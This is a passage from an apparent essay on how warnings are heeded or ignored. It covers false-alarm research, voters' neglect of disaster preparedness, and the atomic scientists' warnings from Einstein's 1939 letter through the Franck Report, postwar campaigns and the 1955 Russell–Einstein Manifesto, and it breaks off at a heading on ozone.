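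LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the rate of false alarms in an experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Each night, participants received a temperature forecast and advice, then decided whether to salt a town's roads. They faced a large penalty if they did nothing and the roads froze. They made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, as the cry wolf effect implies, but also when false alarms were very rare. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

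False alarms can weaken the response to later warnings, but they do so less consistently than officials often assume, and this risk is a poor reason to suppress a well-founded warning. Telling people how likely the harm is seems to help more than trying to remove a few false alarms. It also helps forecasters keep people's trust, since someone who heard that there was a 30% chance of ice has no reason to feel deceived when the roads are dry.

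### What voters reward

Households depend on governments for precautions such as levees and stronger bridges, and elected officials have reason to care how voters respond. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with US presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for preparedness spending beforehand. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

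If each dollar spent on preparedness prevents $15 in losses, spending $10 million would prevent $150 million, but a president who cared only about the next election would still have no reason to spend it. Healy and Malhotra argue that governments therefore spend too little on preparation. The $15 is an average from past programs, whose budgets were small and whose officials could choose the most useful projects. A government that spent a hundred times as much should not expect the same return on every dollar.

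The voters in this study did not necessarily disbelieve the warnings. Many had probably never heard of the preparedness spending, since a larger drainpipe attracts little attention and, when it prevents a flood, people see only an ordinary rainy day. Relief goes to people who know what they have lost, and politicians often visit them. Voters could believe every forecast and still make the mistake of rewarding relief over preparedness, because they cannot see who prevented a flood.

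## The atomic scientists' warnings, 1939 to 1945

Voters had no say over the atomic bomb because almost none of them knew it existed. Between 1939 and 1945 scientists sent warnings about it to a small number of officials, and historians can trace most of these through letters, minutes and diaries. The American government acted on the earliest warning, which was about a German bomb, but rejected most of the advice in later warnings about the consequences of its own bomb.

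### The letter of August 1939

Soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to fear that Germany would use it to build a bomb. According to the Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter*, he and two other Hungarian physicists went to Albert Einstein because Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium, whose country controlled the uranium mines of the Congo. Szilard then drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Einstein to sign. Einstein was also deeply involved in writing and revising it, according to his biographer Walter Isaacson, who is quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*.

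*Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reproduces the letter, which is cautious. Einstein told Roosevelt that scientists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in uranium soon. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs. One carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but it might be too heavy for an aircraft. He also wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He asked Roosevelt to consider appointing someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium and help raise money for research, partly from private donors.

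Experts disagreed about whether the danger was serious. By Szilard's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first dismissed the idea of a chain reaction with "Nuts!" and then put the chance at about 10%. Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, replied that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it.

The economist Alexander Sachs, a friend of Roosevelt's, waited ten weeks for a chance to deliver the letter in person because he feared it would be overlooked. On October 11 he read it aloud to the president and added his own comments. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Roosevelt replied that Sachs wanted "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told an aide that this required action. By November a new Uranium Committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for experiments. But progress was slow, and in April 1940 Einstein was still writing that the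 work needed more speed, a larger scale and a way to raise funds.

Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference to when the United States got the bomb. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others. By early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon, and had not persuaded the government's senior scientists to try. The push came from Britain, where the committee's counterpart, the MAUD Committee, had found that a bomb would be much easier to make. The British sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to explain this, and in late 1941 he convinced Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research. After the war, the government slipped copies of the letter into many early copies of its official history of the bomb. Wellerstein sees this as a kind of self-justification, since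 few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary.

Roosevelt acted on Einstein's warning, but the large program followed a more detailed technical assessment by less famous people. Germany never built a bomb, and American research was not the reason, so the warning was, strictly speaking, close to a false alarm. Einstein later regretted the letter. But spending a little money to investigate was sensible given what anyone outside Germany could know in 1939.

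### Bohr's advice to two leaders

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in England how far the bomb project had advanced. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, described Bohr's response in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in shortened form. Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an unprecedented arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with Roosevelt's authority, to talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would share in scientific and industrial progress, and in return every country would open to the others anything that might threaten the world's security.

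Few people who give warnings have had Bohr's access to leaders. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, took Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, who sent back encouragement. Bohr then met Winston Churchill in London, but Churchill and his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered, and Bohr had little chance to speak. In August 1944 he had a long talk with Roosevelt and came away hopeful. The following month Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about the bomb and called for inquiries into Bohr's activities.

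Oppenheimer points out that Bohr had not suggested informing the world. He had asked for a private approach to Stalin, with any public explanation to come later. Others misunderstood him too. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), written after Bush met with Roosevelt and Cherwell, describes Bohr's ideas as immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control of the bomb after the war. The last of these is nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Roosevelt was worried about security and asked how Frankfurter had learned of the project. In the sequence Mileti and Peek describe for emergency warnings, people have to understand a warning before they can decide whether to believe it, and Bohr's warning failed at the understanding stage.

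Bush shared Bohr's main fear. On September 30, 1944, he and James Conant, another senior science adviser, sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a memorandum about the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. Burr (2005), in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, cites two historians who think Bush and Conant wrote it because Roosevelt seemed to believe that America and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves. So almost a year before Hiroshima, Stimson's advisers had given him the prediction that the Chicago scientists would later make.

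### Szilard's attempts in the spring of 1945

In March 1945 Szilard again tried to reach Roosevelt through Einstein, as he had in 1939. Einstein vouched for Szilard in a letter to Roosevelt without knowing what the warning was, because secrecy rules kept Szilard from telling him. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the memorandum in which Szilard predicted that an enemy could smuggle bombs across the long American coastline in peacetime, drive them into the cities by truck and set them off later. Roosevelt died on April 12 with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk.

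Szilard then asked to see the new president, Harry Truman, but got an appointment instead with James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes was concerned about the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe and thought the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. He refused to pass the memorandum on to Truman. Byrnes accepted that the bomb would be powerful and expected it to work in America's favor.

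### The Franck Report

James Franck's committee at the Chicago laboratory gave the fullest warning, in a report dated June 11. The Franck Report was meant for the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science advisers that Stimson had set up in May to advise on the bomb. It began by arguing that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years. The British already knew almost as much as the Americans, and Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. The Americans also could not control all the uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and was very likely to have some.

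A larger arsenal would not keep the country safe either, because an enemy who feared losing an arms race might strike first, with bombs hidden in American cities. The scientists calculated that ten tons of atomic explosives could destroy at least 500 square miles, and argued that anyone could pick out a hundred areas of five square miles each whose loss would be a staggering blow to the nation. Without an international agreement, they could see no defense except scattering the country's people and industry.

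They predicted an arms race in which other countries might need three or four years to make up the American head start and eight to ten years to draw level.

They therefore argued that a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not an agreement was possible. If one was possible, the attack would destroy the trust it required, because other nations would not believe that a country which had secretly built and suddenly used such a weapon wanted to abolish it. A demonstration in an uninhabited place would damage that trust less. The United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterward, if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. If an agreement was not possible, even a demonstration should wait, because the United States would have a larger lead if the arms race began later.

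The Franck Report proposed controlling nuclear weapons by rationing uranium ore so that no country had enough for bombs or, if nations trusted each other more, by allowing unlimited production and tracking every pound. Inspectors would need real powers, since no nation could stake its existence on another's signature on a treaty.

The scientists also answered the possible objection that Congress and the public had paid for the bomb and would expect to see it used. They replied that the United States had large stocks of poison gas, and that Americans opposed using it even to shorten the war.

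### How the officials answered

The Interim Committee had made its choice before the Franck committee finished its report. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested a demonstration at the Interim Committee's May 31 meeting. The others objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value. The next day the Interim Committee recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible.

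Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that the secretary was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticizing the scientists for not mentioning the lives the bomb would probably save, or the danger that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would bring. Byers points out that the first criticism was mistaken, because the scientists had considered the American lives a surprise attack might save and thought the loss of trust might outweigh them.

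On June 16, Stimson's Scientific Panel of Compton, Lawrence, Oppenheimer and Fermi replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They wrote that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems, but they recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and asking how all the countries could cooperate. On June 21 the Interim Committee confirmed its plan for an attack without warning and advised Truman to mention the weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference. Truman did so in passing, without his interpreter, and said nothing about controlling it, which Oppenheimer thought was "carrying casualness rather far".

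According to Vaynman's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005), the panel discussed the Franck Report before answering, but it is unclear how much anyone else in Truman's administration discussed it. Stimson probably knew the report's basic arguments even if he never saw it, because his assistant George Harrison summarized them for him in a memo of June 26, which is in Burr's collection. The committee had committed to its plan more than three weeks before that memo.

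Szilard made one more attempt in July, on moral grounds. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which he signed with 69 colleagues, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The signers also warned that if rival powers had the bomb and nothing controlled its use, cities everywhere would be in constant danger of annihilation.

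General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. According to the same museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it went from Compton to an army officer and then to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before Hiroshima. Military authorities at Oak Ridge had stopped people from circulating it because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Groves meanwhile asked Lord Cherwell for information he could use against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945).

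### How well the predictions held up

The Franck committee was right about secrecy and roughly right about timing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima, and Britain followed in 1952. But the officials who rejected the committee's advice had made much the same forecast. At the start of June 1945, the Interim Committee estimated that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union in the factories needed to make bombs.

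The scientists underestimated the weapon's power. They expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the one dropped on Nagasaki two months later was equal to about 21,000. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, had estimated in April that each bomb would equal between 5,000 and 20,000 tons, and that later ones might reach 100,000. Groves, who wanted to use the bomb, had therefore given Stimson a more accurate and more alarming description of it than the scientists who wanted to hold it back.

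No one has launched the surprise nuclear attack on American cities that the scientists feared. The scientists may have underestimated how much the threat of retaliation would deter such an attack, or the United States may have been lucky. Eighty years without an attack is too short a period to tell which explanation is right.

The Franck Report's central claim, that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the chance of international control, is impossible to check. Negotiations failed after the attack, as the scientists had predicted, but they might also have failed after a demonstration. Soviet spies were already working inside the bomb project, so Stalin had reason to distrust his allies before Hiroshima. The scientists had hoped that postponing a demonstration would leave him guessing whether the bomb worked, but because of the spies it would not have.

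### Why officials acted on one warning and not the others

Disbelief explains little of the difference between the government's responses in 1939 and 1945. Roosevelt acted in 1939 even though the bomb was a conjecture that leading physicists doubted. In 1945 Stimson's own advisers also expected an arms race, yet the government went ahead with the attack. Officials were less convinced that the attack would make the race harder to stop. According to Burr, the historian Martin Sherwin argues that the Franck committee and Truman's advisers both expected the bomb to shock the Soviet leaders. The scientists thought the shock would make the Soviets distrustful, whereas Byrnes thought it would make them easier to deal with.

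The difference between the scientists' requests seems to matter more. Einstein had asked for a liaison officer, some uranium and a little money to help the country arm itself against an enemy. The Franck committee asked the government to hold back a weapon that was almost ready, in the middle of a war. In June 1945 American troops were still fighting on Okinawa, and their commanders were planning to invade Japan on November 1. Roosevelt would have wasted only a small sum if he had followed Einstein's advice and the danger had proved imaginary. If Truman had held back the bomb and Japan had fought on, he would have had to explain to families why he had not used it. Even someone who thought both warnings equally likely to be right could reasonably have acted only on Einstein's.

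The money and effort already spent probably added to the pressure. In March 1945 Groves recorded telling the under secretary of war that flinching from using the bomb would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorized the work. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, recalled that he and Roosevelt discussed a memorandum that month from an official who was alarmed by rumors of extravagance and feared that the project was "a lemon". These records show that the people in charge worried about justifying the expense, but not that this worry decided the matter, because the wish to end the war quickly favored the same choice.

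Historians disagree about how much of a choice Truman made. Robert Norris, whom Burr quotes, calls it a decision not to override existing plans, while Sherwin and Gar Alperovitz argue that he chose between alternatives. If Norris is right, the scientists had a harder task in 1945 than Einstein had in 1939, because they needed a president to stop a very large effort that would go ahead if he did nothing, rather than to start a small one.

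Access to leaders mattered less than the story of Sachs reading the letter aloud might suggest. Bohr spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill and ended up under suspicion. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, sat on the Interim Committee and proposed on June 27, 1945, that Japan be given a preliminary warning, but his advice did not change the plan either. Einstein's letter of March 1945 had the same drafter, signer and addressee as the 1939 letter, so Roosevelt's response would have made a revealing comparison, but he died before reading it.

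Secrecy weakened the later warnings. It kept Einstein from learning what he was endorsing, made Bohr look like a possible leak, and gave the army a reason to stop the petition. Many people on the project did not know they were making a bomb, so they could not have signed the petition. Above all, secrecy kept the scientists from appealing to the public when officials turned them down.

### The argument that people had to see the bomb used

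Some scientists thought no warning would be enough until people had seen what the bomb could do. In January 1944 Szilard urged Bush to speed up the work, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. He wrote that unless someone used atomic weapons in the war, the public would not understand their destructive power and would not accept the sacrifices peace required. Compton made a similar argument in his note on the Franck Report, but by then Szilard opposed it.

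The Franck committee hoped that an explosion in a desert would be convincing enough. Compton may have been right that a ruined city would move people more. But his argument also required governments that had seen the ruined city to accept the controls that would prevent another. After the war the United States proposed international control at the United Nations, in a plan Oppenheimer had helped draft, but the great powers could not agree on it, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

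## Einstein's regret and how it was received after Hiroshima

After August 1945 the public knew what the bomb could do, and scientists could speak openly about it. Einstein, the most famous of them, had not worked on the bomb and had no say in its use, though popular accounts often say he built it and then repented. Army intelligence had refused him clearance for the project in July 1940, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project*.

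### What Einstein said

On August 19, 1946, *The New York Times* reported on its front page that Einstein deplored the use of the bomb. He was sure that Roosevelt would have forbidden it, and he thought the government had probably wanted to end the war before the Soviet Union could take part. He was criticizing a decision that other people had made, and his criticism was partly a guess, since Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill in 1944 that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration".

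Einstein spoke about his part in the bomb's development in a March 1947 *Newsweek* article headlined "The Man Who Started It All". *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* (Lipscombe, 2019) quotes him as saying that he would "never have lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would fail to produce a bomb. In the American Museum of Natural History's version, he says he would have "done nothing".

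In 1952 Katsu Hara, the editor of the Japanese magazine *Kaizo*, asked Einstein why he had cooperated in making the bomb although he knew how destructive it would be. In his reply, *On My Participation In The Atom Bomb Project* (Einstein, 1952), Einstein wrote that he had taken part by "a single act", signing the letter to Roosevelt. He had known that success would be a dreadful danger for all mankind, but he thought the Germans might well be working on the same problem with a good chance of success, and he "did not see any other way out". He did not apologize. According to Bonhams' *A Closer Look*, the Japanese philosopher Seiei Shinohara challenged his claim in the essay to be a convinced pacifist, and Einstein answered in February 1953 that force was appropriate against an enemy bent on destroying him and his people.

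Einstein's most quoted words of regret come from a private conversation with the chemist Linus Pauling, who campaigned against nuclear weapons and visited him at home in Princeton in November 1954. Pauling made a note outside the house afterward and later copied it into his diary. Madan's *Einstein's mistake* reports that, according to the note, Einstein said he had made "one great mistake" in his life when he signed the letter recommending that atom bombs be made. He added that "there was some justification", the danger that the Germans would make them.

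Pauling was the only witness to Einstein's remark that he had made one great mistake, and the remark suited Pauling's cause. But Pauling wrote it down within minutes and included Einstein's justification, which suited him less, and the full remark agrees with what Einstein had told *Newsweek*. Later writers have been less careful. Popular Science's *Einstein's letter to Japan about atomic bomb fails to sell at auction* attributes the sentence to Einstein's own diary and omits the justification. Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War* changes the one great mistake to the worst mistake of his life.

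A Philadelphia newspaper printed Pauling's account in May 1955, a month after Einstein died. Until then the public had not heard the most famous expression of regret about the bomb, so it had no influence on the decisions of the first postwar decade.

### Regretting a warning

Einstein regretted his warning about a German atomic bomb, which the government heeded but Germany never built. This makes him an awkward example for people who cite him to show that leaders should listen to scientists.

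Einstein's regret also depends on what would have happened if he had refused to sign. He was right that Germany would have failed to build a bomb anyway, but it is much less clear that his refusal would have stopped the Americans, since the British findings of 1941 would still have reached Washington. If the Americans would have built the bomb anyway, he blamed himself for more than he had caused. He was also judging his decision with hindsight. His remarks to *Kaizo* and to Pauling show that he understood this, because in both he defended the choice on the evidence he had then.

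The Rumpus' *why we created the atomic bomb* (2010) quotes another remark, undated, in which Einstein says he would not have helped open "this Pandora's box" had he known that the fear was unjustified. He adds that his distrust of governments was not limited to Germany. He could have criticized his letter on this ground in 1939, without hindsight, because it addressed what Germany might do with a bomb but not what the United States might do with one once Germany was beaten. According to Neffe, in *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb*, Germany was the only target Einstein would have condoned.

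Einstein was not consistent about who bore the blame for the bomb. In November 1946 he told reporters that his campaign came from "the heavy responsibility which physicists have taken upon themselves" by creating it, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein*. In October 1948 a correspondent asked him whether scientists were morally responsible for the bomb, and he began his answer with "No". The auction house Christie's describes the rest of the answer as an accusation against the political world. He may have meant that physicists had a duty to explain the danger but were not to blame for the bombings. That is a reasonable position, but it is not quite what people mean when they call him repentant.

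### Other people who had a part in it

Oppenheimer bore far more responsibility than Einstein, since he had run the Los Alamos laboratory and advised the government to use the bomb. In October 1945 he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman's later accounts of the meeting vary, but he was disgusted and told an aide to keep Oppenheimer away from him. In a letter the next year, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist". Confessing may make a speaker more credible, but it did not with Truman, who had made the decision to use the bomb and may have heard the remark as an accusation.

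In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1947, Oppenheimer made his best-known public statement, that "the physicists have known sin". He did not say that they should have refused to build the bomb, and in Tokyo in 1960 he told reporters that he did not regret his part in its technical success. Like Einstein, he was troubled by what had happened but did not conclude that he should have acted differently, which people miss when they quote only the line about sin.

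In public, Truman never doubted that the bombing had been right, and according to the historian Peter Kuznick, he always insisted that he felt no remorse and had never lost sleep over the decision. Yet in 1948 he wrote to his sister, "It was a terrible decision. But I made it." The day after the attack on Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express permission, and told his cabinet that he could not bear the thought of killing another 100,000 people. Will Thomas, introducing an interview with Wellerstein, writes that Truman developed a deep aversion to using atomic weapons and insisted on strong presidential control over them. Later presidents kept this rule.

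Some scientists were deeply affected by the danger before anyone was harmed. James Chadwick, the British physicist who discovered the neutron, realized in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was possible and began taking sleeping pills. He told an interviewer 28 years later that he had taken them every night since. *Out of the nuclear shadow* (Mian, 2015) also describes how Eugene Rabinowitch, who signed the Franck Report, lay awake wondering whether to tell the American people about the planned attack, but kept it secret. In 1971, after Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, Rabinowitch wrote to *The New York Times* that he would have been right to speak.

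Unlike Einstein, who regretted giving a warning, Rabinowitch regretted not giving his to more people. Anyone who wants a general lesson from the atomic scientists about whether to raise the alarm has to choose between these two regrets.

### How Americans judged the bombings

Some Americans objected at once. Time's *Doubts & Fears* quotes letters to *The New York Times* that called the bombing "simply mass murder". It also quotes a warning from Protestant leaders that other nations would feel free to follow the American example. But a Gallup poll in August 1945 found that 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10% disapproved.

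A *Fortune* poll that autumn offered more choices, and most respondents still did not side with the scientists who had opposed destroying a city. Just over half thought the United States should have used the two bombs exactly as it did, and about 23% wished it had quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender. About 14% would first have dropped one on an unpopulated area, roughly what the Franck committee had wanted, and fewer than 5% would not have used the bomb at all.

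Approval has fallen since, but slowly. Gallup found 57% approving and 38% disapproving in 2005. Pew Research Center found that 56% considered the bombings justified and 34% did not in 2015, compared with 35% and 31% in 2025, when another 33% were unsure. Much of that last drop comes from people who gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, support was about 89% in 1945, 60% in 2005, 62% in 2015 and 53% in 2025. The question also changed, from whether people approved of the bombings to whether they were justified.

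These polls do not show why opinion shifted. The slow pace suggests that much of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones. In 2015, 70% of Americans aged 65 or over supported the bombings, compared with 47% of those under 30. Only 14% of Japanese respondents called them justified that year. Hardly anyone in either country doubts that the bombs destroyed two cities, so the disagreement must be about whether that was justified.

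The account that did most to make Americans feel what had happened was written by John Hersey, a journalist who had no part in the bomb to regret. *The New Yorker* gave its entire issue of August 31, 1946, to his "Hiroshima", which follows six survivors from the moment of the flash. The issue sold out, ABC radio broadcast a full reading over four evenings, and the book version sold millions of copies. The Franck Report had estimated destruction in square miles. Hersey wrote with almost no comment and gave readers the names, places and small details that forecasts usually lack, such as the bookcase that trapped a clerk.

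His success is good evidence that an account of a past catastrophe can move a very large audience. It is harder to find evidence that his account changed what people thought the government should have done. A reader can grieve for the clerk and still believe that the bomb saved more lives than it took, and officials soon put that argument to the public. James Conant, who had helped direct wartime science, worried about the growing criticism and urged Henry Stimson, the former secretary of war, to answer it. In an article published in February 1947, Stimson wrote that he had been told to expect over a million American casualties from an invasion of Japan.

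That figure described something that never happened. Kuznick traces how such estimates grew. In 1945 the War Department predicted 46,000 American deaths, in 1955 Truman wrote of half a million lives, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush spoke of millions. (Stimson's million included the wounded, so it is not directly comparable.) Physical evidence and records, though incomplete, support the estimate that the bombs had killed about 200,000 people by the end of 1945. Any estimate of how many they saved depends on a guess about what Japan would have done without them, and critics who hold that Japan would have surrendered soon anyway are guessing too. Most people's verdict on the bombing depends on this question, which the physical evidence could not settle.

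The argument was still bitter fifty years later. When the Smithsonian Institution planned an exhibition in 1995 around the *Enola Gay*, the plane that bombed Hiroshima, veterans' groups demanded that it remove photographs of the victims and a schoolgirl's lunch box that held carbonized rice and peas. They did not deny that the objects were real, but they evidently expected them to move visitors and change their judgment of the bombing.

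### The campaign for international control

The scientists cared more about preventing the next use of the bomb than about judging the past, and they now had the public's attention. In early 1946 the new Federation of American Scientists put together a cheap paperback of essays, *One World or None*, which sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. That May, Einstein became chairman of the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for the movement. In a January 1947 appeal, the committee wrote that there was no secret to the bomb and no defense against it, and that it could be controlled only through "the aroused understanding and insistence of the peoples of the world".

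The public listened to Einstein about the bomb partly because it thought him more responsible for the weapon than he was. When he published his first article on the bomb in the autumn of 1945, Time reported that people heard him with respect because his equation E = mc² was the foundation of atomic research and his letter had helped start the project. But the equation gives the amount of energy a bomb releases, not a way to build one, and Einstein repeatedly described his part as "quite indirect".

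People respected Einstein but not his remedy, a world government strong enough to prevent war. He had supported a group with much the same aim in Berlin during the First World War. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, he wrote that atomic energy had "merely made more urgent" the need to solve an old problem, because wars were inevitable as long as powerful sovereign nations existed. Someone who thought world government unrealistic in 1914 could accept everything he said about the bomb and still not have changed their mind by 1946.

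International control of atomic energy was a more modest proposal, and it made more progress. The first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in January 1946, set up a commission to plan for the elimination of atomic weapons. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of atomic production in every country, inspectors would look for violations, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed first, and it would not give up the veto. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

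Both governments already knew the bomb was powerful. Each was afraid of disarming while the other cheated, and a more terrifying weapon does not necessarily reduce that fear. Suppose a government expects to lose 10 points in an arms race, 50 if it disarms and its rival cheats, and nothing if both keep their word. It should sign an agreement only if it puts the chance of cheating below 20%, since 20% of 50 is 10. If Hiroshima convinces this government that the weapon is twice as bad as it had thought, the losses rise to 20 and 100. The threshold is still 20%, so the government has no more reason to sign than before.

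The scientists were in effect arguing that the loss from an arms race had grown faster than the loss from being cheated, because the race would end in a war that destroyed both sides. If the loss from the race was 40 points and the loss from being cheated was 100, the government should sign an agreement at any chance of cheating below 40%. But this was a forecast, and the bombing of Hiroshima did not prove it. One country had used two bombs on an enemy that had none, so people could learn little from it about what would happen between two countries that both had them.

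In November 1947 Einstein wrote in *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947) that nothing had been done since the first bomb to make the world safer from war. In June 1948, less than three years after Hiroshima, the Emergency Committee announced that the United Nations talks were about to adjourn indefinitely. It called their collapse one of the most fateful events in history and said that it had "passed almost unnoticed".

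### The hydrogen bomb and the manifesto of 1955

The Soviet test of August 1949 led the American government to consider building a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. It sought advice from a committee of scientists that included Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. These men had helped build the first atomic bomb, whose predicted power had proved real. The committee reported that a hydrogen bomb could probably be built within five years, but advised against building it. The majority wrote that it might become a "weapon of genocide", and a minority went further, calling it an evil thing in any light.

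The people who warned against the hydrogen bomb regretted their part in Hiroshima, but this did not give them lasting authority. Truman rejected their warning and announced early in 1950 that the work would go ahead. Mian notes that their report stayed secret until 1974, so they, like Franck's committee, could not take their case to the public. When the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, his opposition to the bomb was among the charges against him. Supporters of the bomb had also learned from Hiroshima what such a weapon could do, and they did not want Stalin to be the only one who had it.

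On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Fallout traveled a hundred miles and harmed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died. The philosopher Bertrand Russell then drafted a statement for a small group of eminent scientists, and Einstein signed it in the last days of his life. Russell presented it to the press in London on July 9, 1955.

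The Russell–Einstein Manifesto based its warning on two past harms. It said that a new bomb could be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and it cited the Japanese fishermen as proof of what fallout could do. It then went well beyond anything that had happened, claiming that a war with such bombs might put an end to the human race, though it admitted that nobody knew how widely the deadly particles might spread. Ten years after Hiroshima, it complained that the public and even many people in authority still had not grasped the danger, and reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy".

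Like Einstein's essay for *Kaizo*, the manifesto asked for an end to war itself. A statement released with it said that a ban on nuclear weapons might reduce tension but would not be a solution, because countries would make the weapons again in a great war (reproduced by the Festival de Poesía de Medellín in *A statement on nuclear weapons*). No government took up the demand to end war. The world's stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in the mid-1950s to around 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

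The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Scientists also became prominent in the campaign against nuclear testing. Pauling organized petitions, and in April 1962 he joined a protest outside the White House the day before he dined there with President Kennedy. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. When the chairman of the Norwegian Nobel Committee presented Pauling with the Peace Prize, he asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have been concluded at that time without a scientist like Pauling (Abrams, *Linus Pauling*, 2000). The chairman had reason to be generous on that occasion, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments.

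The test ban was much more modest than the manifesto's proposals. Fallout was already reaching people's food, so the harm was present as well as future. Countries could detect large atmospheric explosions from far away, which made cheating difficult, and the nuclear powers could still develop weapons by testing underground. This probably helps explain why the ban succeeded where the plan for international control had failed, although the memory of Hiroshima lent support to both.

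Mian thinks the scientists achieved most when they worked with large public movements, and gives the protests of the 1980s as the best example. Millions of people marched because they feared a future nuclear war, nearly four decades after anyone had last used the bomb in war. He credits them with helping to bring about the 1986 summit in Reykjavik, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The leaders left without an agreement, but the next year they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. It is uncertain how much of this the marchers caused, since Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to want fewer weapons.

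Mian wrote in 2015 that the world had come to accept the early scientists' warnings about the danger of nuclear weapons, but that the prospects for disarmament were still grim. Hiroshima proved the bomb's power but did not settle whether a country was safer with such weapons or without them, so governments that built more bombs and campaigners who wanted to abolish them could both cite it in support.

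## Warnings heeded and ignored in other fields

The nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere when fallout was already reaching people's food. Governments have sometimes acted earlier. The best-documented case is the protection of the ozone layer, which absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States restricted a profitable group of chemicals before anyone had shown that the layer was thinning.

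### Ozone before and after the hole

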